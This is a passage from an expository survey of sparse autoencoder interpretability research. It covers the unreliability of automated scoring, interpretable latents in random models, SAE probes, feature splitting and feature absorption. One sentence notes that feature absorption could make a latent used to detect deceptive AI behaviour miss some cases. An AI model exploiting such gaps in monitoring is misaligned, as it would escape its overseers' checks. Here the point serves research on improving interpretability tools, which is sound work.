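Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the residual stream and reported "mixed success" on MLP layers. Many MLP latents were more interpretable than neurons, but outside the early layers a large share were never active. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, which leaves fewer usable latents than neurons. Their method therefore did not reliably produce the large dictionary that the superposition hypothesis requires.

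Later teams overcame these engineering problems and trained the public MLP dictionaries already described, as well as SAEs for models as large as GPT-4. The 2023 results still show that the method can find recognisable patterns, but their measurements are now less convincing because researchers have since learned how easily automated scores can mislead.

### How far to trust an automated score

If automated scores measure a property of the latent, they shouldn't depend much on which passages the software happens to sample. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this on two language models, rescoring the same latents with different text collections, random samples, explaining models and wordings of the explanation. They compared several kinds of score, including three that recur in the literature:

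- *simulation*, the token-by-token prediction that Cunningham and colleagues used;
- *detection*, in which a model picks out the passages that activate the latent;
- *fuzzing*, in which a model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it.

These choices together affected every score more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation, against less than 7% for the type of SAE. Averages over many latents were fairly stable, so a published average may be repeatable. But for most scores, the ten best latents on one random sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, so a researcher who picks the "most interpretable" latents to study is largely picking at random. Detection was the most stable score and fuzzing the least reliable.

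A scorer may also be able to infer the answer from the test passages alone. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a small scoring model trained without explanations scored 83% as high as the same model trained with them. Much of a good score can therefore come from how the test items were constructed.

### Interpretable latents from untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether SAEs would look just as interpretable on a model that had learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs, with 32 active latents per token, on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

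- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input) and the unembedding matrix;
- a control that used the trained weights but fed the model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

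Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents from each SAE, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to generate explanations of them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Van der Ben and colleagues trust fuzzing scores least, but Heap and colleagues found similar results with detection.

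How can a random network have interpretable latents? Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the input is already in superposition and a random network preserves it. Suppose the embeddings are sparse sums of feature directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z .$$

The sparse list $z$ stays the same and only the directions change, so an SAE may be able to find the new directions. This argument does not strictly hold for the nonlinear layers of a real network, but in a toy example with three features in two dimensions, the structure also remained after a random MLP.

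The other explanation is that random networks amplify sparse structure or even create it. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise through a random MLP, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input was in superposition. The researchers found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them.

Latents in the randomised models tend to be active on one particular token, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero for a latent active on a single token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. Entropy stayed low in the randomised models, but in the trained models it rose from layer to layer, and some latents combined high entropy with a good explanation. A latent for one word is very easy to explain, which is probably why the average scores are similar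 for trained and randomised models. The researchers conclude only that a high average score can't show that SAEs find more in trained models.

Bricken and colleagues ran a version of this control in 2023, shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training a new dictionary on it. Heap and colleagues cite it as a case where automated scores did separate trained from random models. In the original appendix, however, the shuffled model's latents had a *higher* median score for predicted activations than the trained model's, again because so many responded to a single token. The human ratings favoured the trained model, and so did the test of which tokens a latent promotes, where the median was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. A chance result is expected from shuffled weights, since training is needed to give a direction a sensible effect on the output.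 An interpretable pattern of activity can come straight from the text, so tests on the output side are more informative here.

Output tests also have a weakness, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by randomising the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts through the latents.

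The restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal, which makes this result less damaging. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to change. The encoder could also learn when each latent should be active. Still, if a mostly random direction passes the editing test as easily as a fully trained one, passing is weak evidence that the model uses that latent's direction.

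Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than this data, but a reasonably good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the directions are right.

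### Latents as detectors of known concepts

If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, they should be useful for detecting those concepts, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs.

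A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The usual kind is logistic regression on the raw activation vector. For an SAE probe, the researchers found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those alone. They also tried four other standard classifiers on the raw vectors. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This tests whether SAE probes are worth using for someone who already has SAEs available.

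With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes actually beat the other methods on only 2.2% of tasks. They gave no average improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, the conditions where a ready-made set of concepts should have helped most.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found a similar result, with these probes beating ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks. When they also gave the ordinary probes a sensible way to combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

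An interpretable latent can have a label that is too broad or simply wrong. An automated explanation described one latent as responding to mentions of living rooms, and on English text the latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase. A more accurate label would have mentioned English, but no test on English text could have shown this. Another latent identified places in Italy almost perfectly, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

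None of this proves that the model doesn't use the latents. A probe measures what information the latents contain, not whether later layers use it, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Logistic regression detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The regression had the advantage of labelled examples of every feature, which the SAE lacked. But the concepts tested were the data's true features, so the SAE's shortfall came from its dictionary.

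Latents did help with exploring data. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent, apparently for ungrammatical text, often conflicted with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset and was often right. By a majority vote of three large language models, about 25% of the labels were wrong. The single latent did considerably better on those mislabelled sentences than a logistic regression probe trained on the faulty labels. The probe could also have led them to the errors, since most of the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels were ungrammatical too. The SAE's practical advantage was that public tools already exist for looking up what a latent responds to.

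## Feature splitting

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, and this choice affects what the latents represent. In a larger dictionary trained on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent from the smaller dictionary. This is called feature splitting.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define it by the inputs that activate each latent. Let $T$ be the set of inputs on which the broad latent is active, and $T_1,\dots,T_r$ the sets for the narrower latents. The broad latent has split if

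$$T\approx T_1\cup T_2\cup\dots\cup T_r,\qquad T_i\cap T_j\approx\varnothing\ \text{ for } i\neq j .$$

Together, the narrower latents activate on about the same inputs as the broad one. Few inputs activate more than one of the narrower latents, since the sparsity penalty discourages activating several at once.

Splitting does more harm if no general latent remains. Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for punctuation marks, and a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the larger dictionary also keeps a punctuation latent, a comma activates both latents and nothing is lost. If it doesn't, the concept has fragmented. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the language model may use "punctuation mark" as a unit. The larger dictionary would then lack one of the model's features, even though every latent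 in it has a clear label. Feature absorption is an intermediate case, in which a general latent survives but does not activate on some of the inputs it should cover.

### Base64 in dictionaries of growing size

Bricken and colleagues first described splitting in their one-layer model by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same 512 neurons. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to activate on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three base64 latents, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

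The three latents in the middle dictionary together cover roughly what the single latent had covered, but none of them is a general base64 latent. One responds more to letters and another more to digits. These two promote largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower scores to further digits, probably because the tokeniser merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is not followed by another digit. The third responds to base64 that encodes readable text. It looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed its response to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces.

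Other latents split by subject. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as *denominator* and *theorem*. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in machine learning, which promotes *dataset* and *classifier*, and another for abstract algebra, which promotes *quotient* and *subgroup*. An even larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Latents at one dictionary size can both split and merge to form those at the next, so they don't form a neat tree.

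Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters with similar directions, and a smaller dictionary would represent each cluster with a single broader latent. If so, choosing exactly the right dictionary size matters less than it seems. When they compared dictionaries for two separately trained transformers, the median latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They suggest that some of the poor matches arise because the two dictionaries split the same clusters differently.

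The best evidence for this view is that the narrower latents affect the output differently, although the SAE's training did not use the output. The digit latent, for example, gives low scores to further digits, which fits a real regularity in the tokens. The subject-specific latents are weaker evidence. The activation vector for "the" in a machine-learning paper probably carries information about both the word and the subject. A latent fitted to such vectors would promote *dataset* even if the model represented the word and the subject as two separate features. Bricken and colleagues mention that such latents may form a two-dimensional family, with one dimension for the token and one for the context.

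### Groups of neurons that share members

Some of the most direct evidence that splitting follows structure in the model comes from a method that works with the neurons themselves. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) to describe MLP activations as sums of small groups of neurons. The procedure is as follows:

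1. Run the language model on $n$ tokens and collect one layer's neuron activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token.
2. Choose a number of latents $k$ and look for two smaller matrices such that $A\approx DY$. Each column of $D$ is one latent's direction, with a weight for every neuron. Each row of $Y$ gives one latent's strength on every token. The weights may be negative, but the strengths may not. Fill both matrices with random numbers to start.
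3. Hold $Y$ fixed and solve for $D$ by least squares, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to keep the calculation stable:

$$D\leftarrow AY^{\top}(YY^{\top}+\varepsilon I)^{-1}.$$

4. Hold $D$ fixed and adjust every entry of $Y$:

$$Y\leftarrow Y\odot\sqrt{\frac{[D^{\top}A]_+ +[D^{\top}D]_-Y}{[D^{\top}A]_- +[D^{\top}D]_+Y}} .$$

5. In each column of $D$, keep the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
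6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the result settles. From a random start this took about 3,300 rounds on average in Llama 3.1 8B.

In step 4, $[M]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, $[M]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and the multiplication $\odot$, the division and the square root work entry by entry. The ratio is greater than 1 exactly where a larger strength would reduce the reconstruction error. It is never negative, so the strengths can't become negative either.

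In Llama 3.1 8B, the 1% rule leaves each latent with about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. The latent's direction in the residual stream is the weighted sum of those neurons' MLP vectors, so it can always be traced to particular weights. An SAE limits how many latents are active on a token. Semi-NMF instead limits how many neurons belong to a latent, so a general latent and a narrow one can both be active on the same token without a sparsity penalty, which removes one cause of fragmentation.

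Shafran and colleagues applied the method to sentences about days, months and other units of time, and found a latent for each day of the week. These seven latents shared many more of their strongest neurons with each other than with randomly chosen latents. The Saturday and Sunday latents shared some additional neurons. They then gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified different groups of neurons. The table shows how much the scores (logits) of the weekday tokens changed.

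| Amplified neurons | Change for the day's own token | Change for the other days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only in the Monday latent | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Only in the Tuesday latent | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only in the Wednesday latent | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Only in the Thursday latent | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only in the Friday latent | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only in the Saturday latent | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
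| Only in the Sunday latent | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven latents | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

The shared neurons promote weekdays in general, and each day's exclusive neurons pick out that day, in Tuesday's case mostly by suppressing the other days. This result comes from one prompt and one family of concepts. The researchers measured only the seven weekday tokens, so the shared neurons may also promote months or other words.

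Shafran and colleagues ran a broader test on sentences about 50 everyday objects and their parts. They factorised the activations, then factorised the resulting directions again with a smaller $k$, which merges narrow latents into general "parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, narrow latents shared 46% of their most promoted tokens with their parent, against 5% for latents paired at random. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 37% and 0%. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the model. But the second factorisation fits the parents to reconstruct the narrow latents, so the two would probably share many of their top tokens even if the model had no hierarchy. A better control would merge groups of unrelated latents in the same way. The weekday result doesn't have this problem, because the method doesn't require the seven latents to share neurons.

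Shafran and colleagues conclude that splitting in SAEs reflects how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons, and isn't necessarily a by-product of SAE training. The weekday result supports the first part. The model seems to distinguish Monday from Tuesday, so a dictionary that splits a weekday latent into days captures a real distinction. But the result also suggests that the model has a general weekday component, which a fragmented dictionary would not show as a single latent. The researchers also did not check whether the latents that split in any SAE match the groups of neurons they identified.

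### How the neuron groups compare with SAEs

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF latents with the public SAEs for MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test detection, GPT-4o-mini described each semi-NMF latent from its strongest examples, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. The score was the logarithm of the latent's average similarity to the fitting sentences divided by its average similarity to the neutral ones. More than three quarters of the semi-NMF latents scored above zero, and they did about as well as the public SAEs or better. They also beat 100-latent SAEs that the researchers trained on the same data, but this comparison is less informative because the data was only 200 generated sentences and the researchers had trouble training SAEs on so little text.

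For steering, they amplified or reversed each latent at seven strengths and had the model continue "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was, both from 0 to 2. Semi-NMF latents did better than SAE latents in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept. Absolute scores were low, though. In Llama, the combined score for semi-NMF averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer.

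These comparisons used at most 400 semi-NMF latents, while the public SAEs have tens of thousands. More latents usually improved detection, but in one Gemma layer they made it worse. Shafran and colleagues leave scaling to thousands of latents for later work, so these experiments don't show whether semi-NMF latents would keep splitting. Memory is one obstacle, because the method stores every latent's strength on every token. For this reason, *DUNE* (2026) fitted its semi-NMF baseline to only 400,000 tokens. Barez and colleagues report that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs are still limited. Semi-NMF has been useful at small scale. For example, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses it to choose which MLP weights to edit when erasing a concept.

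### Why the loss favours narrower latents

The penalty that favours a single "French recipes" latent over separate ones for French and recipes also tends to remove a general weekday latent. Suppose each day's activation vector is the sum of a component shared by all days and one exclusive to that day. A dictionary with a general weekday latent and seven exclusive ones can rebuild every vector exactly, but so can a dictionary with only seven latents, each pointing along one day's whole vector. The second dictionary has a lower loss. It still contains the shared component, but only as part of seven separate directions.

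*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version of this for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. If one latent is active only when another is, as a labrador latent would be with a dog latent, the dictionary can't be optimal unless the two directions are identical. The proof doesn't depend on how the model represents dogs, so the absence of a general latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the general feature.

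The proof assumes an ideal encoder, which real SAEs only approximate, but Dorrell also checked an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents, no pair violated the optimality conditions on text like the training data, but some pairs did on French Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loan words in English was active across much of the French text, including everywhere a certain grammatical latent was active.

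Looser forms of nesting do occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and looked for pairs in which a broader latent was active on at least 70% of a narrower latent's tokens. When the broader latent was fairly specific, 70% of the pairs fitted a general-to-specific relation, such as news media above Reuters and CNN, which looks like harmless refinement. However, 87% of the narrow latents were nested under a latent that was active on more than 1% of all tokens, too broad to be an informative category. The latents for weekdays were mostly not nested under the latent for time. In a test with word beginnings, where every word starting with "st" also starts with "s", the latents were nested in only 0.8% of 58,104 pairs.

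A dictionary may also split features that have no finer structure. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) shows this with artificial data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, which has only two features to find. According to Shi and colleagues, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight up to about 7.

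The same paper found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob. The order of the two names has only two possible values. The researchers could change it in the relevant attention heads by swapping one averaged vector for another, and the model's prediction then matched the intended one more than 80% of the time. Yet the SAE split this property across at least ten latents, which were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognisable pattern. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different roles.

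A dictionary sometimes uses latents for a direction merely because the activations vary a lot along it. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE trained only on reconstruction that had 593 latents for one such direction. After the first token position, replacing the activation along that direction with its value from other inputs had no noticeable effect on the model. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output had only two latents for the same direction. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that training on reconstruction alone produces latents with more similar directions, which suggests more splitting.

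A larger dictionary captures new concepts as well as splitting existing latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding that, when a dictionary doubles in size, about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest resemble latents from the smaller dictionary but represent the same concepts more sparsely. Shi and colleagues report that adding the new latents to the smaller dictionary cut its reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed some of the information in the activations.

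Still, the loss gives splitting no natural stopping point. By the same reasoning, Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can give each activation vector its own latent. Vectors in the same direction from the decoder's bias can share one, and those very close to the bias need none. This counts against Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, since the latents of an unlimited dictionary could end up representing individual training vectors instead of the model's features. Their largest dictionary was nowhere near this limit, with far fewer latents than training vectors.

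### What the right number could be

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The paper tests this on small networks that learn a few artificial tasks, which limit how many meaningful features there can be. With a weak sparsity penalty, the number of features found kept rising as the dictionary grew, at every size tested. With a stronger penalty it levelled off, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. A stable count is therefore possible but depends on the penalty, and real language models have no known number of features to check the penalty against.

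*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. Suppose that features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can split them into three latents that never overlap: A alone, B alone, and both together. If one records separately whether each latent is on or off, the average cost in bits per token is:

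| How often A and B occur together | Latents for A and B | Latents for A alone, B alone and both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of tokens, as expected by chance | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting reduces the average number of active latents in both cases, so a sparsity penalty always favours it. Description length favours it only when A and B occur together often enough. Description length is therefore a sensible way to limit pointless splitting, but whether it favours a split depends on the text, and two features can occur together often without the model ever processing them as a unit.

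The activations alone aren't enough to count the features that the model uses. The days of the week could count as one feature, seven, or eight (a general feature plus one for each day). Shafran and colleagues' intervention favours eight, because the shared and exclusive neurons have different effects, but an SAE's loss favours seven. The choice matters much more for latents that combine a token with a context. With 1,000 tokens and 100 contexts, the model has 1,100 features if it represents tokens and contexts separately, but up to 100,000 if it has one for each combination.

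Researchers can use interventions to help choose between different feature counts for a layer, changing one component at a time and measuring how later layers respond. But effects vary in size, so the count still depends on how large an effect they are willing to ignore. The right number of features may therefore depend on the level of detail wanted.

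## Feature absorption

A dictionary can have a latent for a general concept and still fail to represent that concept on some inputs. Suppose one latent is active on words beginning with S and another on the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If only the "short" latent is active, and its direction includes the component for the initial S, it has absorbed the general feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues introduced the term in *A is for Absorption* (2024) after finding this case in a public dictionary.

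Ordinary splitting does less harm than absorption. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. A person can find both, and together they cover the concept. Under absorption, the general latent remains and its label looks right, but it doesn't activate on some words that fit the label. People can't find these exceptions by looking at its strongest examples, which only show words that do activate it. Automated scoring is also unlikely to catch them, since the random passages in the test will rarely contain one of the missing words.

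Someone who relied on a latent to detect deceptive behaviour could therefore miss the cases that a narrower latent had absorbed. The Arabic-script latent may be an early example of absorption. It often failed to activate on the prefix "al-", where other latents were active, though Bricken and colleagues' measurements can't confirm that absorption was the cause.

### Why a sparsity penalty creates the gaps

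Let the perpendicular unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the directions of a general feature and a specific one. Each feature has strength 1 when present. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the activation vector $h$ is $d_1$ when only the general feature is present and $d_1+d_2$ when both are.

The obvious dictionary has one latent along each direction. On the joint input both latents have an activation of 1, so the L1 norm is 2. But the second latent could instead point along the sum:

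$$\hat d_1=d_1,\qquad \hat d_2=\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

This latent rebuilds the joint input by itself with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, provided that the general latent stays silent. The following encoder weights achieve that, with no biases:

$$e_1=d_1-d_2,\qquad e_2=\sqrt2\,d_2 .$$

| Input | General latent | Specific latent | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $d_1$ | 1 | 0 | $d_1$ |
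| $d_1+d_2$ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1.41 | $d_1+d_2$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower with absorption. The general latent's decoder direction is still exactly right, and the error is only in its encoder, which subtracts the specific feature.

The geometry is the same as for the "French recipes" latent, but that latent had to be added to the dictionary as an extra, because French text and recipes also occur separately. Here the specific feature never occurs alone, so the dictionary doesn't need a latent along $d_2$. Absorption therefore needs no extra latents and can occur even when the dictionary has exactly one latent per feature. As with "French recipes", penalising the number of active latents instead of the L1 norm also favours the merged direction.

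Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily on the way from the clean solution to the absorbed one. They use a parameter $\delta$ for the amount of absorption, with $e_1=d_1-\delta d_2$ and a specific latent that points along $d_2+\delta d_1$. If that direction is rescaled to length 1, the L1 norm on the joint input is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

The sparsity penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at $\delta=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta=1$. Their proof doesn't fix the decoder vector's length, which gives a penalty of $2-\delta$ and an even larger reduction. The loss falls steadily as $\delta$ increases, so gradient descent can move toward absorption without the loss ever rising.

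That proof assumes perpendicular features of constant strength. Dorrell's result, that an optimal L1 dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is, needs neither assumption. A small rotation shows why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two latents' activations and $c$ the cosine similarity of their directions. Tilt the specific latent's direction slightly towards the general one, by an amount $\varepsilon$, and lower $z_1$ by $\varepsilon z_2$ to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same, and the L1 norm changes by about

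$$-\varepsilon\,(1-c)\,z_2 .$$

This is a reduction unless $c=1$, when the two directions are identical. The step is possible because the general latent is active whenever the specific one is, so there is activation to remove.

Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting with a leftover category, such as "starts with S but is not a word with its own latent". The categories are then mutually exclusive, a structure that an L1 dictionary can represent stably. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, so they rule out the clean pair of latents but don't predict which flawed dictionary will result from training.

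*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies produce absorbed solutions at partial minima of the loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss. Training could therefore get stuck at such a solution even if a better one existed. In the paper's example of absorption, one latent responds to Border Collies and another to the three remaining dog breeds.

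Some recent work uses "absorption" differently. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a general direction replacing specific ones, as when a single fruit latent stands in for apple, banana and pear. Here the term refers to the reverse, where a specific latent takes over from the general one.

### Toy models that relax the assumptions

Few pairs of features in a language model are perpendicular, constant in strength and strictly nested. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained small SAEs on artificial activations, where they could change one assumption at a time. The activations contained four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, and the SAE had four latents. One general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each.

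The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they were independent. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the general one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair but still recovered the two unrelated features.

The next two experiments varied the general feature's strength and then let the specific feature occur without the general one in 5% of its appearances. The table shows sample activations from both.

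| Experiment | Feature strengths (general, specific) | General latent | Specific latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General feature varies in strength | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1, 1 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.9, 1 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75, 1 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Specific feature sometimes occurs alone | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

The first experiment shows partial absorption. A latent with a fixed direction adds the two features in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow changes in the general feature's strength, and the general latent makes up the difference. The activations fit the formula above with $\delta\approx0.78$. The specific latent's activation is $\sqrt{1+0.78^2}\approx1.27$, and the general latent supplies the missing 0.22. When the general feature drops to 0.75 of its usual strength, the specific latent covers all of it and the general latent doesn't activate.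 Someone who saw only the general latent's activation would wrongly conclude that the feature was absent.

In the second experiment, $\delta$ is only about 0.33. Tilting the specific latent further would cause a larger error whenever the specific feature occurs alone, which limits how much absorption can reduce the loss. But this limit depends on the L1 penalty. When a follow-up experiment in the same setting quadrupled it, the general latent stopped activating entirely on joint inputs. Absorption therefore doesn't require one feature to strictly imply another, which matters because loose associations between concepts are much more common than strict ones.

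Chanin and colleagues also found absorption without an L1 penalty. They used a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch instead of a fixed number for each input. With twelve features and an average of two active latents per input, it learned the same pattern. Absorbing the general feature lets the SAE use more of its limited active latents for other features, which improves the reconstruction.

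All these solutions need an encoder that differs from the decoder, so one possible remedy is to tie the weights, giving each latent the same vector for both. A general latent with decoder direction $d_1$ also has encoder weights $d_1$ in that case. Its dot product with the joint input is 1, so only a bias could keep it inactive there, and that bias would also weaken it on other inputs. A specific latent along the sum would have a dot product of 0.71 with $d_1$ alone, so it would tend to be active even when the specific feature was absent.

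In toy experiments, tied weights removed absorption and the SAE recovered the true features. This worked even when ten features had to overlap in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer exact. The experiments did not include a language model, where the loss of accuracy could matter much more. Other proposed remedies change the training objective.

Researchers could also use the mismatch between encoder and decoder to find absorption without knowing the features in advance, by looking for a latent whose encoder subtracts another latent's direction while its decoder does not. Chanin and colleagues suggest this but caution that encoder and decoder weights may differ for other reasons. They also suggest using such patterns to work out which of a model's features are nested.

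### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a token, a concept whose true cases they could list. A language model receives each token as a single unit rather than as letters, so it has to learn the spelling during training. Their prompts give a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and end with a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. Gemma 2 2B does this well.

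"A is for Absorption" trained a logistic regression probe for each possible first letter of a word on the residual stream at the word's position, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. It treated each probe's direction as the ground truth for how the model represents that letter. It then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for the latent whose encoder weights were closest to each probe. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly.

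None of the SAEs matched the probes at detecting first letters. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with many tended to have letter latents with low precision and high recall.

One SAE for layer 3 has a latent for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such words but inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. But its activation on "short" is about five times the general latent's typical activation, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

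The researchers used ablation to test whether this contribution mattered. They measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from the "short" latent and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the latent's S component, and the rest of its direction contributed little to spelling.

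To measure how common this is, they defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the single latent that best predicts it, and count another as part of a split if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps cases like uppercase and lowercase L from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens on which the probe correctly detects the letter but none of the main latents is active. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random 200.
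3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens on which the probe correctly detects the letter. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, but report that a wide range would also work, for example a lead anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0.

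This definition probably undercounts absorption. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive, which excludes partial absorption, and it also excludes cases where several latents share the general direction. It stops working in Gemma 2 2B after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word's position no longer affects the answer.

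Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. They tested hundreds of public SAEs, along with L1 SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs they trained on the Llama model. The absorption rate differed a lot between letters but had no obvious pattern across layers. It was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active latents per token.

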